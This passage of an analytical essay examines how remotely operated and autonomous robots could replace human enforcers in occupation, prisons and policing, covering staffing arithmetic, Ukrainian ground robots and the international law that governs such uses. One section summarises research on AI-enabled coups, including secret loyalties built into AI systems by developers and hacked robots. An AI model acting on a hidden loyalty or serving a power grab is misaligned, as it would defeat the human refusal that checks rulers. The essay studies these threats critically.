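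This does not easily explain Vietnam, where the US dropped about 500 pounds of explosives per resident of the South. Zhukov's theory predicts a higher turning point when rebels have outside help, as the Viet Cong did, which might account for the difference. But in his cross-country data, the turning point was little or no higher in such conflicts. His estimates for extreme repression are also less certain, because very few districts experienced it.

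### What a ruler wants from the people he controls

These results matter less to a ruler who does not need the population. Zhukov (2026) argues in *One-Sided Violence* that an armed group can keep up violence against civilians if it strikes its enemies precisely enough that people submit, or if it has recruits, money or troops from elsewhere and so does not need local cooperation. Robots and remote weapons would presumably make the second condition more common, since a ruler who had them would need fewer local recruits and guides.

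A ruler who wants an empty border strip can fence it and shoot anyone who enters. If his money comes from an offshore oil field, he may lose little when a rebellious town stops working. He can then seal off or destroy the town with a small force, so its residents get little protection from the fact that no machine can search a flat or carry away a protester.

Most rulers also want people to keep the factories open, bring in the harvest and pay taxes, and they want to know who is planning the next revolt. Shelling and demolition undermine nearly all of these aims. Tags and frozen accounts do much less damage because they leave a person alive and often working, but they depend on that person believing that someone will come if he cuts off the tag.

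## Remote operation by a small trusted force

Someone has to go and find a man who cuts off his electronic tag, but the people who watch the cameras, talk through the loudspeakers and steer the robots can sit hundreds of kilometres away. A ruler could therefore manage with fewer enforcers well before robots become autonomous.

Remote operation would save labor mostly by reducing the time guards spend waiting. A guard at a quiet gate may have only six minutes of work an hour, so one operator in a control room could cover five such gates and be busy only half the time.

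The operator is also safe from the crowd, and the ruler can recruit operators from wherever the regime has the most support. The factory militiamen in Leipzig presumably knew some of the marchers, but an operator in another region would not, and he could keep his work secret from his neighbours.

Distance may also make people more willing to obey. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants at Yale to give a man electric shocks, which were fake. About 65 percent went up to the highest voltage when the man was in another room, but only 40 percent did when he was in the same room, and 30 percent when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate. Critics think many participants suspected the deception, so the exact percentages are doubtful.

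### What an operator can't see or feel

Suppose it takes 0.2 seconds for the picture to reach the operator and for his command to reach the robot. A ground robot driving at 15 kilometres an hour covers about 80 centimetres in that time, which rarely matters on an empty road. The delay matters much more when the robot is holding someone. If a man jerks his wrist away at 2 metres per second, even a fairly soft robot arm (1,000 N/m) pulls on it with 400 N before the operator can react, which is two and a half times the factory limit for sustained contact. The robot therefore needs fast reflexes of its own, so remote control does not remove the need for robot skill.

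The operator also can't feel whether the man is tensing up or going limp. Some controls pass forces back to the operator's hand, but they tend to shake when the signal is delayed, because the operator is correcting for a force that has already changed.

Cameras give a remote operator a narrow view. In Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine, describes steering a robot towards a suspected bomb in Afghanistan in 2013. He took nearly forty minutes to get it down a shallow ravine. None of its four cameras showed what its tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres to compare the pictures while the rest of his team waited in the open. The robot also lost contact behind buildings or in ditches, and this was the most common reason his team's missions failed. The team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand.

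Ukrainian units switch between radio, satellite links, fibre-optic cables and relay drones to control ground robots, and all of these can fail. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that a single trip may need hours of uninterrupted control and that Russia has used special systems to jam the satellite service Starlink since mid-2026. The RAND commentary *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that cables are immune to jamming but that a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut them.

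Remote operation has fewer connection problems in a prison, where engineers can run cables through the walls, than in a town, where a patrolling robot needs radio. Governments often shut down mobile internet to hinder protesters, so a government that relied on robots would need to run them on a separate network.

Several robots may need the same operator at once, often for the same reason. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis usually treated a dead light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm this. So many requests arrived at once that some taxis waited at junctions and blocked traffic.

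### How many people each machine needs

Driverless taxis ordinarily need few remote workers. Waymo said in early 2026 that it had about 70 on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They give the cars guidance but do not steer them. In 2023 its rival Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, yet *The New York Times* reported that it employed about 1.5 operations staff per car. The number of remote assistants is therefore a poor guide to the total staff. A taxi can also usually stop and wait for guidance, which a robot in the middle of an arrest cannot do.

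Ukraine has far more experience with machines that people steer. Its ground robots carried out 25,143 missions in August 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Most of these missions delivered supplies or evacuated the wounded. Bidochko writes that each additional drone still generally requires another operator. She cites a manufacturer's estimate that at most 1 percent of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

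Running a robot often takes more than one person. Asia Times describes a supply run with a driver, a co-pilot who navigated and a soldier with a shotgun to protect them from drones. On the way back they found another of their robots broken down on the road and sent a third machine to tow it. Not every unit has a spare robot to send, and Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* reports that soldiers of another brigade walk several kilometres under threat of drone attack to recover a robot with a flat battery. Brigades also keep workshops of ten to twelve people to repair and modify their machines, according to Modern War Institute.

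*Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* (Watling, 2024) argues that robots move soldiers to other jobs instead of reducing their number. Watling, a land warfare specialist at the British think tank RUSI, once accompanied a Ukrainian unit that needed eight people in the field to fly one autonomous reconnaissance drone. By the 2010s, keeping one American Reaper drone on watch could involve as many as 150 people, mostly because people had to analyse what it recorded. Watling accepts that two people could oversee the fire of a platoon of robots with anti-tank missiles, but others would have to repair the robots, tow them out of soft ground and keep watch while those two slept.

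RAND likewise concludes that remotely operated ground robots do not drastically reduce the total number of personnel. Their main benefit is that the operator survives when the enemy destroys the robot.

Remotely operated robots seem to save most of the labor on supply runs. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone* reports that carrying 500 kilograms to a position can take up to ten soldiers, while one robot can do it alone. If the round trip takes six hours on foot, ten soldiers work a total of 60 hours. A crew of three that steers a robot there and back in two hours works a total of six, and a workshop of twelve that supports 20 deliveries a day adds about five hours per delivery. The robot then saves around 80 percent of the labor, though recovering broken-down machines would reduce the saving.

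However, most close-contact tasks are unlike carrying supplies. A robot can replace ten porters because it is stronger, but ten travellers with suitcases still need ten searches, and an operator has to steer the robot through each one. For this kind of work, RAND's conclusion is probably right unless the robot can do much of the search by itself.

#### Twenty kilometres with little steering

Until recently, ground robots could do little by themselves. An analyst told Defense One in February 2026 that they needed constant attention because navigation was still hard, and that their operators had to stay in frequent contact with the crews of the drones overhead.

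In October the Ukrainian unit Khartiia reported that a ground robot drove itself for 93 percent of a 20-kilometre route on a supply run in the Kharkiv region, with an operator steering the other 1.4 kilometres. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) explains that another vehicle first scanned the route with lasers to build a 3D map. The robot then used cameras to recognise the road and avoid obstacles.

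The unit's commander said the operator had changed from a driver into a dispatcher, but this did not free the operator for other work. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reports that the crew used the time saved to watch for mines and Russian drones. Having one operator control several robots is still a goal.

If robots needed steering only 7 percent of the time, one operator could in theory handle 14 of them. But if each robot needed help independently of the others, two or more would need the operator at the same moment about 26 percent of the time. With five robots, this would happen about 4 percent of the time, which may be acceptable for delivering supplies, since a robot that isn't under fire can wait by the road.

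Typical routes are much harder than this one. InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026) reports that the AI can so far handle only 20 to 30 percent of such a route on average. An operator who has to steer the rest of the way can hardly supervise a second robot.

But progress is quick. In December the manufacturer Tencore said its AI had driven ground robots on a 17-hour front-line route (Katola 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). One Ukrainian unit already assigns five bomber drones to a single pilot to save manpower (Mukhina 2026, *One pilot, five bombers*).

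### How many teams must be on standby

Even a very good remote system would need people to go to a site when a robot can't handle a problem. Suppose a state runs 50 checkpoints and prison wings by remote control, and each needs a human team twice a day, for an hour each time. That is 100 hours of work a day, enough to keep 4.2 teams busy on average. But calls come at random, so five teams would often all be out when another call came.

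The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang solved this problem for telephone exchanges in 1917. Let A be the average number of teams the calls would occupy if there were always one free, and N the number on duty. The chance that all of them are busy is:

(Aᴺ / N!) ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ/N!)

When the average need, A, is 4.2 teams, a force of nine teams is fully busy 1.6 percent of the time and a force of ten is fully busy 0.7 percent of the time. The state therefore needs ten teams, more than twice the average need, to keep the chance that all are busy under 1 percent. Erlang's loss formula assumes that a caller who finds every line busy gives up. If the sites wait for a team instead, the state needs eleven.

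So far the teams arrive instantly. Travel keeps them busy for longer:

| Travel each way | Team time per call | Teams busy on average | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 4.2 | 10 |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 hours | 6.3 | 13 |
| 30 minutes | 2 hours | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 hour | 3 hours | 12.5 | 21 |

Adding teams does not shorten the drive. With 16 teams, one is nearly always free, but it still arrives half an hour after the call, far too late to save a prisoner who has stopped breathing or to break up a fight that lasts thirty seconds.

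The state could base the teams closer to the sites, but teams split into small groups share their spare time less efficiently. If it divides the 50 sites into ten clusters of five, each cluster needs three teams to stay under 1 percent, even with no travel, for a total of 30 teams.

Remote operation could still greatly reduce the number of staff needed. Filling one post around the clock takes five employees, so keeping four enforcers at each of 50 sites takes about 1,000. With remote operation, sixteen mobile teams of four would take 320 employees, one operator for every five sites would add 50, and two workshops of twelve would add 24, for a total of about 400. This 60 percent saving depends on robots handling all but two hours of work a day at each site, which no robot of late 2026 could do at a busy checkpoint. Most of the remaining staff would be in the mobile teams, doing the same close-contact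 work as before.

#### When everyone calls at once

Erlang's formula also assumes that one call does not make another more likely, which is false in an uprising. If calls come from 25 of the 50 sites within the same hour, about eight of the 16 teams are already out on average, so the remaining eight can help only eight sites and 17 get no help. The teams may also be needed at each site all day instead of for an hour. To be sure of covering every site at once, the state would need 50 teams, and it would save almost no staff except the guards who used to stand alongside those teams.

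The state's opponents could stage a few incidents at one end of a city to draw the teams away before attacking at the other, much as Hamas overwhelmed the Gaza fence by crossing it in dozens of places. The state would then have to give up some sites, call in the regular army or let the operators use weapons.

A small force can still win if it faces its opponents one at a time. For example, it can arrest the organisers of a strike before the strike begins if its surveillance is good enough to find them. Its small size matters most when many people act on the same day without much planning, as in Leipzig.

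### Replacing people with loyal machines

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Advanced AI could remove this check by letting a leader replace those people with systems loyal only to him.

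Such loyalty would not arise by default, since many people would want military AI to follow the law. But a head of state usually has legitimate authority over the army and can ask for systems that obey him. Developers might train robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, and the army might deploy them in a hurry during a war or another crisis. Developers could also build in a secret loyalty to themselves, or someone could hack the robots.

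The plotters would not need to automate the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Afterwards, the new ruler could replace even his own supporters with AI, and labor strikes against him might achieve nothing.

This argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts and controls robots that can fully replace soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say this is far beyond the systems of April 2025, but that many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible within five or ten years. Remote operation would give a ruler a weaker version of this power much sooner, letting him rely on fewer loyal people but not do without them.

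A few battalions might be enough for him to seize power but far too few to control the population afterwards. During the coup, he may need to hold only a few buildings in the capital for a few days, whereas the occupation requires somebody to answer the calls from all 50 sites for years.

#### Operators, technicians and suppliers can refuse

The people who run the machines can refuse as the militiamen did, and some could do more damage than a militiaman who stays at home, because a technician who disables a control server may stop every robot in a province. Operators can also refuse without admitting it. Links fail often, so an operator who doesn't want to drive a robot into a crowd can claim to have lost the video feed, and his commander would need a technician to check.

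Technicians with the right skills are also hard to replace. According to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, Ukrainian units that buy robots from many developers need very good specialists who know a dozen different systems. The alternative is to buy from only one or two developers, but then a missile strike on a factory or a missing delivery of Chinese parts can leave the units without robots.

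Suppliers can interrupt a service from abroad, as Microsoft did to the Israeli army's Unit 8200. In October 2026 Zelensky said that restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, had stopped 2,000 of Ukraine's Bars drones, according to h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026). The drones' crews could do nothing about the restrictions, which the Pentagon said it had not ordered.

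#### Fewer people are easier to choose and watch

A ruler could reply that he would much rather worry about 400 people than 1,000. He can pay them better, house their families near the palace and pick only those he trusts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates would refuse to act against a crowd, and his security service can identify half of those 200. If he needs all 1,000 candidates, he has to take all 200 refusers. If he needs only 400, he can choose them from the 900 the service did not identify, and about 44 of the 400 will refuse.

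He can also supervise the operators more closely, because they work in a few rooms and software can record every command they give. If one of them stops controlling his robot, a colleague in another city can take it over within seconds.

This reply is convincing for operators, who are interchangeable. It works less well for technicians, because a ruler may have only five candidates who understand the control software, too few for him to reject the doubtful ones. It hardly works for foreign suppliers, whom he can neither select nor watch. He could make his own chips and satellites, but that takes a large industry, which would bring back many of the people he wanted to do without. The mobile teams are also a problem, because they make up most of the 400, they meet the crowd face to face, and nobody can control their bodies remotely.

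A small force that controls all the machines can also use them against the ruler. Rome's Praetorian Guard, which was supposed to protect the emperor, murdered Pertinax in 193 and then auctioned off the throne. Rulers often guard against this by dividing their forces into rivals that watch each other. Splitting the 50 sites between two separate commands would raise the number of mobile teams needed from 10 to 14, not counting travel, and each command would need its own technicians.

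If AI could also repair the robots and maintain their software, the technicians would lose most of this power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers before then, and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Having many manufacturers is not enough if their machines share a weak point. More than 200 companies make ground robots for Ukraine, but Bidochko points out that jamming Starlink affects every robot that relies on it, regardless of manufacturer.

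## What the law requires of enforcers, and whether a robot can meet it

Even a ruler with reliable satellite links and loyal technicians may break the law by giving a task to a robot. Most of the rules on occupation, capture, prisons and policing predate these machines, and their drafters assumed that every enforcer would be human, but the rules still apply when a robot does the work. Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary* quotes the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, as saying that the law of armed conflict covers past, present and future weapons. A state therefore owes a captive the same treatment whether a soldier or a robot caught him.

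Some of the texts bind every state, partly because they have become customary law, which applies even to states that never signed. Others bind only the states that joined.

| Text | What it covers | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Regulations (1907) | occupation and land warfare | all states |
| Third and Fourth Geneva Conventions (1949) | prisoners of war; civilians in enemy hands | all states |
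| Additional Protocol I (1977) | fighting and surrender | its members, not including the US or Israel, though the duty to spare those who surrender is also customary law |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | arrest, detention, right to life | its members, not including China |
| UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) | policing | a non-binding standard |
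| Mandela Rules (2015) | prisons | a non-binding standard |

### Occupying territory without soldiers in it

Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations, an occupation exists where a hostile army's authority "has been established and can be exercised". Lawyers call this effective control. Article 43 requires the occupier to restore public order and safety as far as possible, and to respect the existing laws unless absolutely prevented.

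Israel withdrew its soldiers from Gaza in 2005 but kept control of the airspace, the sea, most crossings and the population register. In its *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024), the ICJ held that a state can keep effective control without troops on the ground if it can still enforce its authority, "including by making its physical presence felt within a reasonable time". The court concluded that Israel still had some of an occupier's duties in Gaza, in proportion to the control it had kept.

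So a state that replaced its garrison with cameras, gates and robots would remain an occupier as long as it could send people back quickly. It is less clear whether robots alone could begin an occupation. Grote (2024), in *The Janus Face of ‘Effective Control’*, reads the opinion as implying that a state must first establish control by being physically present. Otherwise every strong state would be occupying its weaker neighbours because it could invade them. No treaty specifies whether a robot counts as presence. But under Article 42, occupation depends on who holds authority, so a court would probably count robots as presence if they had driven out the local government.

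The Fourth Geneva Convention requires an occupier to secure food and medical supplies as far as it can, and to accept relief deliveries if the population runs short. A state whose robots could close roads but not run a clinic might argue that it had never exercised authority over health care. Grote fears that the ICJ's wording leaves room for this argument. But the court also held that an occupier must administer the territory for the benefit of the local population, which counts against the argument.

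According to the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Obligations of Israel Advisory Opinion*, the court went further in 2025 and called Israel an occupying power in Gaza, while accepting that Israel's duties could grow or shrink with its control. The article calls this approach highly controversial. If the approach prevails, a state that automated only part of an occupation would have to work out which duties came with that part.

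#### Permits, searches and demolition

The Fourth Convention allows an occupier to take measures of control and security that the war makes necessary, so a permit system is not unlawful in itself. But Article 33 forbids collective penalties. If Israel's blocks on people who shared an attacker's surname were punishments, they violated Article 33, and an app that applied them perfectly would also have violated it, only more quickly. Israel could reply that the blocks were precautions, so a restriction's purpose matters as much as how accurately a computer applies it.

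Robots could make it easier for soldiers to obey the law when they enter buildings. The Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits using civilians as shields, and in 2005 Israel's High Court banned a procedure in which soldiers sent Palestinians to the doors of wanted men. Soldiers can lawfully send a robot instead. But Article 53 forbids an occupier to destroy property, with a robot or otherwise, unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Blowing up a house to save a few hours of searching would not meet that test, although blowing up one full of explosives might.

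### Accepting a surrender

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. The ban applies when the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, that a person belongs to one of these groups. A person loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

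The article does not list the gestures that count as surrender. The Russians near Kharkiv held up a piece of cardboard, which a human watching a video feed could read. Software would have to recognise signs its developers had not thought of, and distinguish a man lying wounded from one lying in ambush. If it recognised 98 percent of surrenders and 250 people surrendered, it would attack five of them. The law sets no acceptable error rate, but a commander who knew of this one could hardly claim that the five deaths were unforeseeable.

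A remotely operated robot can make it safer to give people time. A soldier who waits to see whether a surrender is genuine may die if it is a trick, but a robot's operator would lose only a machine.

Forces must do more than stop attacking people who surrender. In February 2007 the crew of a US helicopter in Iraq reported that two men they were pursuing wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that nobody could surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed both men, according to military records that WikiLeaks published in 2010. Article 41 makes no exception for aircraft. If unusual combat conditions prevent captors from evacuating prisoners, they must release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety. A robot that cannot bring a prisoner back would presumably have to let him go.

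The Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war from public curiosity, and Just Security notes how quickly a prisoner's picture can spread once someone posts it. Units and manufacturers that publish a robot's video of people surrendering to it risk breaking this rule if viewers can recognise the faces.

### Running a camp or a prison

Article 39 of the Third Geneva Convention places each prisoner-of-war camp under the "immediate authority" of a commissioned officer from the regular armed forces. He must have a copy of the Convention and make sure the guards know its contents, and he is responsible for applying it. Article 99 of the Fourth Geneva Convention also requires a responsible officer for places of internment, though he may come from the regular civil administration. EJIL:Talk!'s *GC IV* describes internment as non-criminal detention of a person whose activity poses a serious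 security threat.

A state therefore may not put software in charge of a camp. But neither article sets a minimum number of guards, so one officer could lawfully command a camp where machines did most of the work. It is unclear how far away the officer could be. "Immediate authority" suggests that the commander of a prisoner-of-war camp must be close by, while Article 99 requires only "authority".

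Under Article 6 of the Fourth Convention, most of the Convention lapses in occupied territory one year after military operations generally end. Article 99 is among the provisions that lapse, although people whom the occupier still holds keep their protection. In 2024 the ICJ removed most of this exception by holding that the occupier's duties continue in full if local authorities have not resumed governing by then.

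Automatic guns around a prisoner-of-war camp would be hard to justify. Article 42 of the Third Geneva Convention allows guards to use weapons against prisoners only as an extreme measure, even during an escape, and only after suitable warnings. A machine can play a warning, but a person has to judge whether shooting is the last option.

Milder surveillance is lawful within limits. Just Security reports that a 2025 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, accepts electronic bracelets and video surveillance for people in internment and says cameras may discourage guards from abusing internees. Collecting biometric data must be proportionate to a legitimate purpose, and the data need strong protection. Video calls do not replace an internee's right to visits.

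#### Searches and human contact

The Mandela Rules require searches in ordinary prisons to be necessary, proportionate and respectful of privacy. They also require prisons to record who carried out an intrusive search and why. Trained staff of the prisoner's own sex should conduct strip searches in private, and only when absolutely necessary.

A robot has no sex, so it is unclear how a prison would apply the rule that prisoners be searched by staff of their own sex. If an operator watched the search on a screen, the rule's purpose would require at least that the operator be the same sex as the prisoner. A scanner that made undressing unnecessary would fit the rules better, since they encourage alternatives to intrusive searches.

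Under the rules, staff in direct contact with prisoners should normally be unarmed. Singapore's PROTECT robot carries pepper spray into the yard, but its operator is in a control centre. The prison service could argue that this satisfies the rule because no armed officer is near the prisoners, but a prisoner facing the robot might see little difference between it and an armed officer.

A heavily automated prison could easily break the rule on solitary confinement. The Mandela Rules define solitary confinement as holding someone for 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and prohibit it beyond 15 consecutive days. Meals through a hatch and conversations with a language model would not count as meaningful human contact. The prison could comply by letting prisoners spend the day together instead of adding staff, but it would then need someone to respond to fights.

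### Arrests and force by the police

A police officer must justify force by what a person is doing, whereas a soldier in battle may attack an enemy fighter simply for being one. Under the Basic Principles, officers must try non-violent means first, use only as much force as the offence and their lawful aim justify, and get medical help for anyone they injure. They may shoot with intent to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

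Officers must also identify themselves and warn people before shooting, and give them enough time to comply. They can skip the warning if it would put them at undue risk, endanger someone else or be pointless. A man with a knife can cross seven metres in about a second and a half, so an officer may have no time to speak. A robot can give the warning and wait, even if the man might stab it, unless he is running towards somebody else.

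Article 9 of the civil rights covenant adds duties that begin with the arrest. Police must tell a person why they are arresting him when they do it, and must promptly bring anyone held on a criminal charge before a judge. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, normally regards 48 hours as enough time to do this. It also wants the detainee to appear in person, partly so that the judge can see how the police have treated him.

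Language models could help with the first duty by explaining an arrest in the person's own language. But the committee expects the explanation to include enough facts to show what the person is accused of, and a red signal on a soldier's phone contains none. If a security service keeps those facts secret, a robot can't supply them, however fluent it is. Someone also has to take the detainee to court, which may mean moving a person who refuses to walk.

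The ICJ confirmed in 2024 that the covenant also applies in occupied territory. States can suspend Article 9 in a public emergency, as Israel did when it joined in 1991, but only as far as the emergency requires.

### Heyns's case against autonomous force

The South African lawyer Christof Heyns, who was the UN's investigator on unlawful killings from 2010 to 2016, thought autonomous weapons were even harder to justify in policing than in war. In *Human Rights and the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems During Domestic Law Enforcement* (2016), he argued that police have a duty to protect the public, including the suspect, and must judge each case personally. Software may classify a man as a threat because he resembles earlier threats, but the law requires a decision about whether this particular man, at that moment, leaves no alternative to force.

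Heyns's second argument was about dignity. A person facing a human officer can appeal to the officer's conscience, but a machine that decides by itself treats the person as a target to process. This objection would remain even if the machine made fewer mistakes than people do. Heyns concluded that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in policing.

Others reply that robots could use less force. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a military robot need not protect itself and so has no reason to shoot first out of fear. His argument is persuasive for policing too, because the Basic Principles allow an officer to shoot in defense of himself or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and someone who attacks a robot threatens only property. If police followed these rules, they would have to let him destroy even an expensive robot rather than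 kill him.

But a robot steered remotely by an officer has the same advantage, because the officer is not in danger either. The reply is therefore a much better argument for sending a machine to the door than for letting it decide whether to shoot. Heyns also recognised that police who operate a robot remotely, and so run no risk themselves, may resort to force more readily.

His standard is harder to apply to an arrest without weapons, because a robot holding a man's wrist has to adjust its grip without waiting for its operator. If an officer decides to seize the man and sets the maximum force, the officer arguably keeps meaningful control even though the machine makes each adjustment. No treaty settles whether that is enough control. The Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states should not use autonomous weapons in war or peace unless it has been established that their use respects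 the right to life, but it did not say what evidence would establish this.

### San Francisco's week of lethal robots

San Francisco debated whether to let police use robots to kill on an officer's command. In July 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive that killed a gunman who had shot five officers dead. A later California law required local politicians to approve policies for military equipment, so San Francisco's police had to submit their rules to the city's Board of Supervisors.

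On 29 November 2022 the board voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and this risk outweighed any other option. Only a few senior officers could authorise it. The police said they did not plan to arm the robots with guns but might attach explosives to them. After protests, the board reversed itself on 6 December, banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

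The first version largely matched the Basic Principles on protecting life. It would also have passed Heyns's test of human control, because a human would have made the decision. However, explosives are poorly suited to the duty to minimise injury, because they can't injure someone only as much as is needed to stop him.

### Face recognition in the European Union

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition on people in public places, with three exceptions:

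- searching for particular victims, such as abducted or missing people
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes

Police need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they may start without it but must apply within 24 hours. They also can't make a decision with adverse legal effects for someone based only on a match, so a red signal would not by itself justify an arrest.

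Police in an EU city would break the ban if they used a system like Red Wolf to check every passer-by. But the Act does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army could use the same software at a checkpoint. The ban also does not cover a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport, because the gate verifies a claimed identity instead of searching a crowd. Under the Act's preamble, prisons and border control areas do not count as public places. The ban therefore largely excludes the places where face recognition saves enforcers the most work.

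### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN secretary-general wanted negotiations on an agreement to start that year.

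Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, reports that about 100 states supported binding rules at the review conference in Geneva in November, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The veto weakened the text on the last night. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes a draft from about 2 a.m. on 21 November that would have had states "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the outcome he describes matches the news agencies' reports.

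States now have until 2028 to produce an instrument that may or may not be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while activists complained of two more years' delay. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Three days later, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026).

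Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as governments did with the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could then agree on strong rules, but the US, Russia and Israel stayed out of both those treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

Even a binding agreement under the present convention would not cover most close-contact tasks. The convention applies to armed conflict and excludes riots and similar disturbances, so the agreement would not apply to a police robot sent against demonstrators. A definition limited to lethal weapons would also leave out pepper spray and a gate that controls who may pass.

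### Who answers for a robot's wrongful act

A court can't punish a robot, but the state that uses it remains responsible. Article 29 of the Fourth Geneva Convention makes a state responsible for how its agents treat protected civilians, whether or not an individual is also to blame. A government probably couldn't avoid responsibility by arguing that a robot is not an "agent", because officials chose the robot, gave it its task and sent it out, and the state is responsible for what they do.

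Finding an individual to prosecute gets harder as the human does less. Suppose a robot shoots a man who has raised his hands.

| How the robot was working | Who might face charges | What a prosecutor would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated | the operator and anyone who ordered the shot | that the operator saw the raised hands |
| Supervised autonomy | the person watching, or his commander | that he noticed in time and could have stopped it |
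| Autonomous | the commander who sent it | that he knew it would do such things |

The doctrine of command responsibility holds commanders liable when they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. It fits robots badly because a robot can't commit a crime, so the commander may have had no crime to prevent. The International Criminal Court also generally requires intent and knowledge, so an officer who was merely careless about testing might escape conviction. National courts can use lesser charges, such as manslaughter.

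Victims could sue the manufacturer, but in the United States a 1988 Supreme Court ruling often protects contractors who built equipment to the government's specifications. States in the UN weapons talks agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible and that accountability can't pass to machines, but they set no procedure for ensuring this. A state could apply the principle by naming a responsible officer for every deployment, much as Article 99 requires for internment, and by requiring someone outside the force to keep the robot's recordings.

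### What the law can do against a state that ignores it

The ICJ also found in 2024 that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. Advisory opinions are not binding, and Diakonia's *Two years on persistent defiance of international law* (2026) says the finding has gone unheeded. Other states can still respond to such a ruling by stopping arms sales or trade, and suppliers can withdraw their services, as Microsoft did from Unit 8200.

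The International Criminal Court can prosecute individuals, but it has no police. In 2023 it issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of children from occupied Ukraine. When he visited Mongolia in September 2024, the authorities there had a legal duty to arrest him but gave him a state welcome instead. More capable robots would not have changed this, because the Mongolian government did not want to arrest him.

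A state's own courts can do more, as long as its officials still obey them. Israeli judges helped get the surname blocks lifted, though they have also upheld many security restrictions. In a dictatorship, the enforcers may be the last people able to apply the law. Under the Basic Principles, states must not punish officers who refuse unlawful orders to use force, and obedience does not excuse officers who carry out a manifestly unlawful order to kill if they could have refused.

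Enforcers have saved lives by acting on their duty to disobey unlawful orders. On 29 October 1956 Israeli border police had orders to shoot Arab villagers who broke a new curfew, including workers who were still in the fields and had not heard of it. At Kafr Qasim they killed nearly 50 people. In other villages, officers under the same command let the workers go home. An Israeli court later ruled that soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order and convicted eight of the men from Kafr Qasim, all of whom were free by 1960.

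A robot with the same orders would have fired in every village unless its developers had trained it to refuse. A government could require such training for the robots it buys, and a court could test them with orders like the one given in 1956. But a ruler planning to give such orders would have a strong reason to remove the safeguard first, and current international law does not explicitly require him to install it.
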